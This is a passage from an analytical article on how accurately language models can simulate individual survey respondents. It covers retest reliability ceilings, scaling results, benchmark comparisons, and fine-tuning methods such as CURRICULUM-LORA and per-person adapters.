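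Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people decide. In one experiment, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, gave no other information, and asked them to vote in four such races. Voting for A every time gives the best odds, but 45% of people didn't, and the average across eight such experiments was 50.5%. Some people may have split their votes deliberately to hedge, which weakens this as evidence of randomness. The 23.0% is more convincing because it comes from people answering an identical question twice.

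How often people change their answers also depends heavily on the question. Jenke and King found that almost no one changed their answer about gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long, seven-point question about environmental regulation. In a 2007 analysis of the General Social Survey, Duane Alwin estimated reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects lasting differences between people. Reliability averaged 0.85 for factual questions and 0.66 to 0.68 for the rest. Michael Hout and Orestes Hastings also found in 2016 that attitude questions were less reliable than factual ones.

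The gap between facts and attitudes is wider in those averages than in the repeat surveys by Park and colleagues. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but people's own inconsistency may explain more of the difference in predictability than the American study suggests.

### What retest agreement implies

Under simple assumptions, retest agreement is not the ceiling on a simulation's accuracy but the lowest value that the true ceiling could have.

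Suppose a person chooses each option with a fixed probability and decides afresh every time. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ, the chance of choosing the first option twice is p₁². The expected agreement between two answers is therefore:

A = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

Even a predictor given these exact probabilities has to pick one option. It does best by picking the most likely one, which is correct with probability M, the largest of the p's.

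M can't be lower than A, because A is a weighted average of the p's and an average can't exceed its largest member. M also can't be higher than √A, because M² is one of the terms that add up to A. The same limits hold for averages over many people and questions:

average agreement ≤ average best accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

A resident who would vote for a lift nine times out of ten gives the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A predictor that always predicts "for" is right 90% of the time. It does better than her own earlier answer because that answer is sometimes the unusual one. A perfect copy of her would be as changeable as she is, so it would also match her only 82% of the time.

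Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their answers when asked again, so the best possible accuracy in predicting those answers lies between 79.5% and 89.2%. For questions with two options, the upper limit falls to 88.4%, given by (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2, where A is the share of answers repeated.

| Retest agreement | Best accuracy, any number of options | Best accuracy, two options |
|---|---|---|
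| 47% (Jenke and King's environmental question) | 47–68.6% | – |
| 60% | 60–77.5% | 60–72.4% |
| 77% (Jenke and King's average) | 77–87.7% | 77–86.7% |
| 79.5% (Park and colleagues) | 79.5–89.2% | 79.5–88.4% |
| 90% | 90–94.9% | 90–94.7% |

Where the ceiling falls in the range depends on which side of the old argument about attitudes is right. Suppose that, on two-option questions, people have completely firm views on 59% of answers and flip a coin on the other 41%. They would repeat 79.5% of their answers, and no predictor could average more than 79.5%, because it would get only half of the coin flips right. This is close to Converse's picture. If people instead lean towards one option on every question, choosing it with a probability of 88.4%, they would also repeat 79.5% of their answers, but a predictor that always chose that option would score 88.4%. This is closer to Zaller and Feldman's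 picture, or to people with firm preferences who occasionally answer by mistake. Two interviews aren't enough to distinguish these cases, because both produce the same rate of agreement.

### When people remember or really change their minds

The calculation assumes that people forget their first answer and that their probability of giving each answer stays fixed. Memory makes people look more predictable than they are. If Park and colleagues' participants repeated a remembered answer a fifth of the time, agreement on the rest would be (79.5 − 20) / 80, or 74.4%, and the ceiling would lie between 74.4% and 86.2%.

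A real change of mind has the opposite effect. Someone who firmly supports a lift, then firmly opposes it after hearing what it costs, gives contradictory answers even though both were predictable at the time. If this happened with 5% of answers, agreement on the rest would be 79.5 / 95, or 83.7%, and the ceiling would lie between 83.7% and 91.5%.

Lasting changes of mind probably explain little of the inconsistency in people's answers over two weeks. Jenke and King's respondents had only minutes to change their minds, yet they contradicted themselves about as often as people in a 1948 study who reported their vote choice twice, a month apart. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey examined answers over longer periods to 183 General Social Survey questions on attitudes and behaviour. The pattern was complex, but it fitted people having settled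 dispositions better than people actively updating their views.

Memory is harder to rule out. Jenke and King cite an earlier study in which none of 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question, but people can remember a position they took without mentioning it or even recalling the question.

If a person's probability of giving each answer shifts from day to day with their mood, other answers from the same day can reveal that mood. A simulation given those answers could then predict the original response better than any simulation given only the person's long-run tendencies.

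### What the available information allows

The retest ceiling applies to a predictor that knows each person's probability of giving each answer. A real model has to estimate those probabilities from the information the researcher provides, which may leave much uncertainty about how the person will answer.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate these problems by dividing prediction error into two parts. For an outcome Y, information X and a prediction f(X):

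average squared error = average variance of Y among people with the same X + average squared distance between f(X) and the true mean for those people

The first part, irreducible error, exists because people who look identical in the data still have different outcomes, and only different information can reduce it. The second part, learning error, comes from failing to work out the right prediction from the data, and a better method can reduce it. For simulated residents, irreducible error includes both the randomness in a person's answers and any stable views that the prompt doesn't reveal.

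Lundberg and colleagues' evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition whose results Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. It used data from a long-running study of American families with a child born around 2000. Teams received thousands of pieces of information collected between the child's birth and age 9 and predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. The score was R², which is zero for predicting the average for everyone and one for perfect prediction. The best R² for grades was 0.19, and the winning entries did only modestly better than a regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

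The zero point of R² matters for the same reason as the modal baseline. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which reanalyses the entries from 160 teams, reports that only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted. Predicting "no eviction" for everyone would have been right about 94% of the time without identifying any family at risk.

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose child's grades were much better or worse than predicted. Some failures came from events after age 9. One boy moved his online schooling to the basement for a term and played video games. Others came from things nobody had measured, such as an elderly neighbour who got a girl ready for school every morning. Still others came from crude measurement. A girl who said she was "not very close" to her mother,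 the lowest option, had physical fights with her.

The residents' study avoids most of the first problem because residents gave their life history and their answers in the same interview. The other two problems apply fully. A resident telling their life history can leave out the neighbour they have been arguing with over a parking space, or reduce years of resentment to "we don't get on".

A broader test suggests that the six outcomes weren't unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used data from the same families to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For the median outcome, the selected model's R² was only 0.01 higher than a single-variable regression's. The study used conventional statistical methods, so its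 results don't show what a language model could do with the same data.

Some outcomes were much more predictable. R² was 0.63 for whether the parents were married to each other, about 0.6 for the child's height at 15, and 0.53 for household income. A model using only sex and height percentile at age 9 predicted height nearly as well as the best model. Height was predictable mainly because the researchers had measured nearly the same thing at 9. For opinions, the equivalent is an earlier answer to a similar question.

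Cantrell and colleagues also cite a study in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than large population registers, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

Scales that combined several questions had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. This difference would be expected from Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder's work, because combining answers cancels out some of the noise in each one. Chen and colleagues could test whether the same happens with residents by combining, say, all seven lift questions into a measure of willingness to share costs.

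### How much a profile explains

Short profiles often explain little about people's current judgements, even though these may be easier to predict than life outcomes years in the future. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) examined ten sets of ratings in which people judged things like whether a post was toxic or an email was polite. The people's recorded characteristics, mostly demographics and sometimes attitudes or behaviour, explained at most 10.6% of the variation in ratings. For the 2012 American presidential vote, characteristics that included political attitudes explained 71.9%.

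Hu and Collier then had language models answer survey questions and found that the models predicted people's answers better when such characteristics explained more of the variation. The best model captured 81% of the variation that a linear regression trained on real answers could explain, so the main problem on these questions was often that the characteristics explained little. The regression is a weak standard, though, because it ignores interactions between characteristics.

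Longer profiles help less than their length suggests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, measured how much each item in a profile reduced the uncertainty about a person's answer on party preference, immigration or religion. The profiles had between 76 and 200 items, and a typical item removed only 1 to 2% of the uncertainty. The most informative fifth of the items provided about half of the total information, ignoring overlap between items. A researcher would therefore gain more from finding the few relevant questions than from collecting many others, although finding them requires some people's real answers.

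### A conventional benchmark for the American interviews

One way to estimate how well the available information can predict a person's answer is to train a conventional statistical model on it. Park and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a method in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. The model learned from other participants' answers to the target question, predicted each person's answer from their demographics and other survey answers, and scored 72.6%.

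Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.3% when prompted with a person's other survey answers. The trees scored 3.3 points higher. They had roughly the same information about the person, so most of their advantage probably came from being trained on other people's answers. That part of the model's shortfall is learning error. When the prompt also included the person's interview, Opus 5.5 scored 72.8%, about the same as the trees.

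A fine-tuned language model scored 75.2% when given both the interview and the survey answers, so 73% is not the limit of what can be predicted from that information. The higher score is still 4.3 points below the lowest possible ceiling implied by retest agreement, and 14 points below the highest. Neither figure shows how much closing the remaining gap would require new information about the person.

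Park and colleagues also estimated how well the simulations would do without random variation. They divided the correlation between simulated and real answers by the square root of the product of two consistency scores, one for the people and one for the simulations. On questions with ordered options, this raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.74. It would be close to 1 if people's inconsistency were the only problem, so the simulations also missed a good deal of what was stable about people's views.

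### The residents' unknown ceiling

The residents were not interviewed a second time, so nobody knows the ceiling for their questionnaire. It could be lower or higher than in the American study. A question about an unfamiliar cost-sharing scheme takes effort to understand, and Jenke and King found that harder questions produce less stable answers. But the residents deal with parking and repairs every day, some questions were factual, and the researchers chose 60 people who had given clear answers, all of which should make answers more stable.

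Still, people's inconsistency alone is unlikely to explain the plateau. Under the simple assumptions above, the best possible accuracy is at least as high as retest agreement. If the best prompted model's 49.7% were the highest possible accuracy, residents would have to change at least half of their answers when asked again. The least stable of the eleven questions that Jenke and King compared for complexity had a change rate of 53%, and a rate that high across a whole questionnaire would be very unusual.

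The rest of the shortfall must come from information missing from the prompts or from learning error. Training a conventional model on the same residents wouldn't show which, because 60 people are too few to learn from. If that model scored 50%, its own learning error could be the cause, even if the life histories contained enough information for much better predictions.

A second interview would at least show how much of the shortfall comes from residents changing their own answers. Asking half of them the same questions two weeks later would provide about 1,150 pairs of answers, enough to estimate retest agreement to within two or three points. If a second visit is impractical, the researchers could follow Jenke and King's advice and repeat a few important questions later in the same interview.

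## Do larger models do better?

A larger model may reduce learning error by making better use of the prompt, but it can't supply facts about a person that the prompt leaves out. In the residents' study, size made little difference among the best models. Other researchers have found that predictions of survey answers improve steadily with model size. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because much of that improvement comes from better predicting how people answer in general, which doesn't help distinguish one resident from another.

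### More compute, smaller errors

Researchers usually measure the scale of a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token of training text.

In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) evaluated 85 models from an earlier study by Held and others. The models had 0.2 to 12 billion parameters and took between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations to train. They shared one architecture and learned from the same web text, so differences between them reflect scale rather than better data or methods. For each compute budget, the researchers used the best balance of model size and amount of training text.

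They then measured each model's loss, the penalty for giving low probabilities to what people answered or did, on three kinds of data. One, Psych-101, is a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments. Another, Americans' Changing Lives, is a panel study that questioned the same people six times between 1986 and 2019.

| Data | What the model predicts | Variation in loss explained by compute |
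|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | How a demographic group's answers divide among the options | 85% |
| Psych-101 | A participant's next choice in an experiment | 97% |
| Americans' Changing Lives | A person's answer in 2019, given their earlier answers | 88% |

Loss fell steadily with compute on all three, even though none of the models was trained specifically for these tasks. Apparently, a model learns something about how people answer surveys just by predicting web text. But these percentages measure only how regular the improvement was, not its size or the models' accuracy.

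### Canada and Pakistan

Ziems and colleagues tested 35 open base models with up to 70 billion parameters. They combined each model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming into one measure of general ability, and checked how well this measure predicted the model's loss on the World Values Survey.

The answer varied widely between countries. General ability explained 60% of the variation for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. A model that is better at most things is therefore likely to be better at simulating Canadians, but not necessarily at simulating Pakistanis.

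The researchers attribute this to the training text. In a sample of a billion tokens, they counted 27,107 mentions of large Canadian cities, 3,627 of Pakistani ones and 761 of Burmese ones. Across the countries they compared, the number of mentions had a correlation of 0.7 with how closely models' general ability was linked to how well they simulated that country's respondents.

Ziems and colleagues expect rapid progress in Canada and in China, which had 15,235 mentions. But the World Values Survey asks about subjects people write about a great deal, such as the importance of family and religion. Chen and colleagues asked residents about local matters, and simulations of those residents may not improve as quickly.

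### Would 83 times the compute be enough for Myanmar?

For the World Values Survey, the loss is the KL divergence between a group's real distribution of answers and the model's prediction. The lowest average loss among the 35 models was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times as much compute would bring Myanmar's loss close to zero.

That estimate doesn't follow from the scaling law they present, which relates loss L to compute C:

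log L = β log C + α

Loss follows a power law in compute, so multiplying compute by a given factor always multiplies loss by the same amount. The slope β for Myanmar is −0.25, so 83 times the compute would multiply the loss by 83^(−0.25), or 0.33, and the divergence would fall from 0.48 to about 0.16. Cutting the divergence to a tenth of its original value would take 10,000 times the compute.

The researchers calculated the 83 as 10^(0.48/0.25), which assumes that loss falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in compute. That is a straight line against the logarithm of compute rather than a power law, and it is unclear from the paper which of the two the slope describes. A straight line would soon take the divergence below zero, which is impossible, so it would have to flatten at some point, probably well before zero.

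Even a perfect model wouldn't reach zero divergence on these data. Some groups have as few as 30 respondents, whose answers differ by chance from those of the wider group they represent. For a question with k options and n respondents, this sampling error adds about (k − 1)/(2n) to the divergence, or 0.05 for four options and 30 people.

### The panel study

Predictions of how particular people would answer in 2019 were much harder to improve. The best of the 35 models, Yi-1.5-34B, was right 65% of the time, with a loss of 0.9. Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy by another five percentage points would require reducing the loss by 0.36, which would take over 1,000 times more compute.

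The exact multiple is very uncertain. Yi-1.5-34B was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which would take roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. That is about 7,000 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the scaling law, and the forecast extends the law another thousandfold. The researchers cite a similar law that accurately predicted the loss of a model trained with 300 times the compute of its largest run, but their own extrapolation is far longer. They describe their forecasts as rough estimates of magnitude.

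They also put an upper bound of 77% on accuracy if current trends continue. This appears to come from extending the straight line between loss and accuracy. If accuracy rises by 5 points for every 0.36 drop in loss, it reaches about 77% when loss reaches zero. But a loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct answer a probability of 100%, so its accuracy would also be 100%. Either the line bends or the loss can't get that low, so the 77% doesn't measure how predictable people are.

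The 65% is also hard to judge without knowing how often people gave the same answer in 2019 as in 2011. Still, we would expect slow progress if much of the remaining error comes from events that happened between the two surveys and aren't in the prompt.

### Tasks that didn't improve

Some of the psychology experiments looked more promising. In one, the best model predicted 72% of choices, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that 40 times the compute would raise this to 90%. But they don't expect scale alone to help with at least a third of the experiments. In one of these, loss didn't fall with compute, and in seven others, loss was only weakly related to accuracy.

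Loss can improve without a change in accuracy. Suppose a model raises the probability of a person's actual answer from 0.30 to 0.40, but still gives another option 0.45. The loss on that answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but the model's top choice remains wrong.

The researchers then checked whether fine-tuning would reveal a benefit from size that had not appeared with prompting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on transcripts from Psych-101, then tested the models on five experiments where performance had scaled badly and, for comparison, two where it had scaled well.

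In four of the five, the largest model was not significantly better than the smallest in either family. These experiments studied:

- choices between options whose payoffs were related to one another
- learning several tasks in turn without forgetting the earlier ones
- learning from similar tasks that could require different strategies
- choices between risky gambles.

The fifth study did show a significant benefit from model size. It examined whether students' preference for immediate rewards explained how they explored unfamiliar options. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning helped here by matching the model to an unusual group.

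Larger models did significantly better on both comparison experiments, so a shortage of training data can't easily explain the other four results. But the largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a benefit might appear only in much larger models.

Several of the experiments that scaled badly depended on differences between people, as simulating residents does. The researchers note, for example, that the same person's attitude to risk can vary from one session to the next. A larger model can't remove that kind of unpredictability.

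### SimBench

*SimBench* also shows gains from size, but it scores only how well models predict the distribution of a group's answers. A perfect match scores 100, and predicting an even split between the options scores zero. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models with up to 405 billion parameters. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. The benchmark predates models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so current models may score higher.

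Hu and colleagues describe the gains as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same number of points. But the gains seem smaller among the largest models. Post-trained Qwen2.5 models scored −12.0 with 3 billion parameters, 23.8 with 32 billion and 27.6 with 72 billion. That is about 35 points per tenfold increase between 3 and 32 billion parameters, but only about 11 between 32 and 72 billion. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored 28.4, about the same as the largest Qwen2.5.

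The first version of the paper suggested that further scaling "may well lead to highly accurate LLM simulators", while the published version emphasises diminishing returns.

More reasoning before answering made little difference:

| Model | Score with less or no reasoning | Score with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
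| o4-mini | 27.8 | 29.0 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that people often answer by rule of thumb, so a model that deliberates carefully moves further from how people think. Park and colleagues also found that reasoning effort made no difference in their simulations of Americans, which they scored person by person.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divided questions the base models did better. For a question with two options, the point where base models start to do better corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24.

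The researchers attribute this to the different goals of the two kinds of training. Next-token training heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something that occurs, so the model learns to spread its probability over everything people might say. Post-training rewards good responses, so the model learns to concentrate on one of them. They estimate that post-training added 6.5 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and subtracted 1.7 points by narrowing their predictions.

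This trade-off matters less for exact-match accuracy, which rewards picking the likeliest option every time.

### Newer models and the same Americans

Park and colleagues first built their simulations with GPT-4o and later rebuilt them with Claude Opus 5.5. Unlike the 85 models that Ziems and colleagues compared, these two differ in training data and methods as well as scale. The comparison therefore shows the effect of overall progress rather than size.

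| What the model received | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |

Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o, whether the models were given an interview or only demographics. But GPT-4o with an interview was five points more accurate than Opus 5.5 with only demographics. For these questions, a two-hour interview with the person raised accuracy about twice as much as using the newer model did.

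The prompts also changed between the two versions. GPT-4o's prompt had included notes it had written about each person from the viewpoint of four kinds of expert, and instructions to reason step by step. To isolate the effect of the model, Park and colleagues gave a series of OpenAI models the same prompt and the interviews of 50 participants. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 70%, the same as Opus 5.5.

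The accuracy gap between smaller and larger models narrowed in newer generations. GPT-4o mini was 6.8 points less accurate than GPT-4o, although some of that gap came from missing or misformatted answers. GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Luna were only 2.0 and 1.2 points behind their full-size counterparts, respectively. When the prompt includes an interview, the size of a recent model seems to matter little.

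It is less clear that the newer models understand individuals better. If Opus 5.5 were better at working out opinions from someone's life story, it should have gained most when it had the most information. In fact, its advantage over GPT-4o was only 0.2 points larger with interviews and survey answers than with demographics, a difference that could easily be chance. (A given gain may be harder to achieve at higher accuracy, so this doesn't rule out some improvement.)

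Part of the gain may come from consistency. When Park and colleagues ran the same GPT-4o interview simulations twice, only 79% of the answers matched, while Opus 5.5 gave the same answer twice far more often than people do. Random variation lowers accuracy because it sometimes replaces the model's best guess with a worse one. After the researchers corrected the correlations between simulated and real answers for this kind of noise, the two models were indistinguishable on the General Social Survey. Asking GPT-4o each question several times and keeping its most common answer would show how much of the four-point gap disappears.

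Opus 5.5, the newer model, was also worse in some respects. When the models had only demographic information, GPT-4o's answers varied 94% as much as people's, and Opus 5.5's varied 70% as much. When the models used interviews to simulate five psychology experiments, GPT-4o typically exaggerated the effects by a factor of 3.3, and Opus 5.5 by a factor of 5.2.

### Knowing a population and knowing a person

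GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-72B were tested in both *SimBench* and the residents' study. On *SimBench*, GPT-4.1 was clearly better at predicting groups, scoring 34.6 to Qwen2.5-72B's 27.6. The two were almost equally accurate at predicting individual residents. The questions and languages also differed between the studies, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that better knowledge of groups doesn't make a model much better at telling individuals apart.

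Park and colleagues found a sharper contrast between matching group totals and matching individuals when they compared their simulations with the public 2022 General Social Survey, which sampled different people. On average, 7% of the public survey's answers would have to change to match the participants' totals, compared with 11% for the best simulation. But the public survey's most common answers matched 56.3% of participants' individual answers, while the best simulation matched 71.8%.

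Knowing the population helps a model predict individuals only until it reaches the modal baseline. With demographics alone, GPT-4o scored 3.1 points below the American baseline of 59.3%, and Opus 5.5 scored 1.1 points above it. Much of that improvement could come from better knowledge of typical American answers or from greater consistency, rather than from a better understanding of individuals.

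This would also explain the flat results in the residents' study. The best prompted models were already close to the modal baseline, and to do much better, a larger model would need more information about each resident or a better way of using the information it has.

The other individual-level results fit this explanation reasonably well. In the panel study, where the model had to predict a particular person's answer years later, accuracy rose very slowly with compute. It rose faster in many of the psychology experiments, where the model could see the person's earlier choices in the same task and the rewards they received.

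Chen and colleagues could test the explanation by adding to every prompt the community's overall distribution of answers, calculated from residents outside the test. This would give small and large models the same information about the population. Ku and colleagues included such distributions in their Taiwanese prompts, and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss scored slightly lower than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Those models come from different developers, so a better test would compare several sizes from one family. If the larger models then predicted residents' answers more accurately, they would be making better use of the life histories.

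## Does training on people's answers close the gap?

A prompt about one resident leaves out how everyone else answered, but fine-tuning can add this information. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on residents' answers and reached 51.6%, against 49.7% for the best prompted model. Park and colleagues gained more than six points by fine-tuning on Americans' answers. One likely reason for their larger gain is that their training data included other people's answers to the test questions, while Chen and colleagues' training data did not include the test questions.

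### How CURRICULUM-LORA works

Chen and colleagues' method, CURRICULUM-LORA, trains a LoRA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model with about 7 billion parameters. The only training targets are residents' answers to the ten reference questions. With 60 residents, that gives at most 600 examples, and probably about 460 after unusable answers are removed.

Each training example goes through four steps:

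1. The software picks one resident's answer to one reference question as the target.
2. It draws some of the same resident's other reference answers at random.
3. It builds a prompt from an instruction to reply with an option number, the resident's life history, the sampled questions and answers, and the target question.
4. It adjusts the LoRA weights to make the resident's actual choice more probable. The penalty covers only the option number and the marker that ends the reply, so the model doesn't learn to reproduce the life history.

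The curriculum is a schedule for the second step. At step t of T, the number of sampled answers is:

k = 1 + 8 × t / T, rounded down

The prompt contains one reference answer at the start of training, five halfway through and nine at the end. The researchers wanted the model to learn how a life history relates to an answer before learning how a resident's answers relate to each other. This steady schedule scored 51.6%, while four schedules that added answers faster scored between 50.5% and 51.1%. The comparison doesn't include a version with a constant number of answers, so it's unclear how much increasing the number gradually helps.

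During testing, the prompt contains the life history and all ten reference answers. The software picks the option number to which the model assigns the highest probability instead of having the model write a reply, so the answer is always a valid option.

### A small gain in accuracy and a large one in cost

The 51.6% is an average over three training runs. It is 1.9 points above GLM-5, the best prompted model, a difference the researchers call "a real but modest gain".

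The fine-tuned model's lead over GLM-5 may be smaller than it looks. The researchers tried 720 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the LoRA rank, and kept the one that scored highest on the test questions. Some of the lead must therefore be luck. If all 720 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would still score about 1.6 points above the average. The real inflation is probably smaller, because similar settings tend to get similar scores. GLM-5 also benefited from selection, but it was the best of only 18 models. The researchers could have avoided the problem by choosing the settings on some of the questions and reporting accuracy on the rest.

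The saving in cost is much larger. Answering the whole test cost 0.41 yuan, the price of about five minutes on a rented graphics processor. GLM-5 cost 16 times as much and GPT-4.1 93 times as much, but Qwen2.5-72B, which was about as accurate as GLM-5, cost less than four times as much. These figures leave out the cost of training, which included 2,160 runs to find the best settings. But a local authority would pay for training once, and could then afford to simulate many versions of a policy.

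### What ten questions can teach

The researchers also varied what the prompts contained during training and testing. Accuracy across the 16 combinations ranged from 46.5% to 51.6%. These are six of them:

| In the training prompts | In the test prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Life history and reference answers | Life history and reference answers | 51.59% |
| Life history and reference answers | Reference answers | 51.39% |
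| Reference answers | Life history and reference answers | 51.20% |
| Life history | Life history and reference answers | 50.11% |
| Neither | Life history | 50.07% |
| Reference answers | Life history | 46.53% |

When this model had ten of a resident's answers, removing the life history from the test prompts lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, far less than the likely chance error. The table therefore gives little support to Chen and colleagues' conclusion that life histories and reference answers reinforce each other.

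With prompting alone, the life history added 3.1 points on average, perhaps partly because it gave general clues about the community. A fine-tuned model could already have learned those clues from the training answers.

The combinations with no personal information in the test prompts support this explanation, since they all beat the best question-only score from prompting by more than nine points. Training on ten questions seems to have taught the model a good deal about how these residents answer the other 40. For example, it may have learned that they tend to choose favourable or moderate options. Some of the difference could also come from the fine-tuned model always giving a valid answer.

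Fine-tuning can also do harm. The lowest score came from a model that had learned to rely on reference answers but received only a life history. How much harm is unclear, because the paper calls the comparison model, in the "neither" row, the base model in one place and describes it as trained without context in another. If that model had no fine-tuning, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with a life history scored slightly higher than GLM-5.

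### New people, familiar questions

Park and colleagues divided their 1,052 participants into five groups, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on four of them, and predicted the answers of the fifth. They repeated this until they had predictions for everyone. Each version of the model was therefore tested on new people answering questions it had seen in training. It could learn from about 840 people's answers to the 150 scored questions, or up to 126,000 examples.

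| Qwen3.5-27B | Accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with interview and survey answers | 69.0% | 48% |
| Fine-tuned with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| Fine-tuned with demographics | 62.2% | 14% |

The last column uses the formula given earlier, which measures progress from the modal baseline (59.3%) to retest agreement (79.5%). By this measure, fine-tuning closed more than half the gap left after prompting.

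Training on the target questions helps in two ways. Suppose a model is trained on 40 residents' answers about who should pay for a lift. It can learn which answer is most common and match the modal baseline by giving that answer for every resident. It can also learn which details about a resident help predict the answer. Perhaps residents who resent paying for the car park also want only the lift's users to pay. A model that wasn't trained on the question has to infer the most common answer and the relevant details from general knowledge.

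Fine-tuning on common answers isn't enough without information about the individual in the prompt. The version fine-tuned with demographics beat the modal baseline by only 2.9 points, while the version fine-tuned with interviews and survey answers beat it by 15.9, even though both were trained on the same number of answers to the same questions.

Fine-tuning also made the simulated population more realistic. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, including variance compression and exaggerated differences between liberals and conservatives. The version fine-tuned on interviews and survey answers reduced these distortions by a median of 69% compared with Claude Opus 5.5 prompted with demographics. Prompting Opus 5.5 with the same interviews and answers reduced them by 54%.

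The benefits didn't extend to every task. On personality, real and simulated trait profiles correlated at 0.84 for the fine-tuned model, about the same as the 0.86 for Opus 5.5 with prompting alone. In the economic games, the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer. Its average error was 0.24, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. A single answer can beat the average without any information about individuals, because the median minimises this kind of error.

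Chen and colleagues also tested residents who were new to their model. They fine-tuned it on between 10 and 50 residents and tested it on the rest:

- With 10 residents in training, it scored 48.9%, below the 51.2% of the best prompted model.
- With 20, it scored 54.6%, ahead of the best prompted model's 52.0%.
- With 30, it reached its highest score, 56.2%, and it stayed above 54% with 40 and 50.

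The test group changed each time, and with 50 residents in training, only ten remained for testing. But the scores of the three prompted models in this comparison changed by less than two points between the first test group and the last, while the fine-tuned model's score rose by seven, so an easier test group can't explain most of the improvement.

Oddly, the model did better on new residents than on those it had trained on, for whom it scored 51.6%. The paper doesn't say whether training in this experiment included other residents' answers to the test questions. If it did, the American results would lead us to expect the higher scores; otherwise, they are harder to explain. Either way, the paper's conclusion that about 30 interviews are enough for a community is premature, since it rests on one neighbourhood and small test groups.

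### Learning a group or learning a person

A model can also appear to learn how background shapes opinion when it has only learned to recognise the people in its training data. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested for this with ratings of texts instead of survey answers. About 2,600 Americans had given 147,000 ratings of how polite, offensive, intimate or positive texts were, or whether a chatbot conversation was safe. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on some of these ratings. Alongside each text, the model received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number for the rater, both, or neither.

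When the model predicted how raters in the training data would rate new texts, demographics improved its predictions somewhat. Each rater's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID number gave no further benefit. When the raters were not in the training data, demographics made almost no difference.

To find out why, the researchers compared raters whose combination of demographic characteristics was unique with raters whose combination was common. Nearly all the benefit of demographics came from the unique combinations. If only one rater is a Black man in his early sixties with a postgraduate degree, that description identifies him as well as an ID number would, and the model learns how he rates texts rather than how similar men do.

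Life histories could also let the model recognize residents from training, since no two are alike. The main test of CURRICULUM-LORA can't rule this out, because it used the same 60 residents in training and testing. But recognition probably contributed little to the score, since removing the life histories from the test prompts barely changed it, and the model did well on new residents.

The finding is also limited to four characteristics, none of them political, and people's ratings of emails may depend less on their background than their views on abortion do. Park and colleagues likewise found that demographics helped little with new people, even after fine-tuning. But those people's interviews and survey answers helped a great deal, so models can learn patterns that carry over to new people when the prompt is informative enough.

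### A small adapter for each person

If a model learns well from a particular person's answers, one option is to give each person their own adapter, a small set of added weights. Separate LoRA adapters take a lot of storage, and one trained on only a few dozen answers can easily memorise them instead of learning anything general. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduces both problems by sharing most of the adapter across people.

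They first train one LoRA on everybody's answers. They then rewrite its update to each table of weights as a combination of 64 separate adjustments, each with its own strength. For each person, they train only a small table that changes these strengths and how the adjustments mix, plus a simple correction:

W(person) = W₀ + U(Σ + C)Vᵀ + αβᵀ

W₀ is the original table of weights. U, Σ and V contain the shared adjustments and their strengths, while C, α and β are specific to each person. C has 4,096 numbers (64 × 64), compared with 524,288 for a separate LoRA of the same rank. A variant called Aplaud+ compresses C further.

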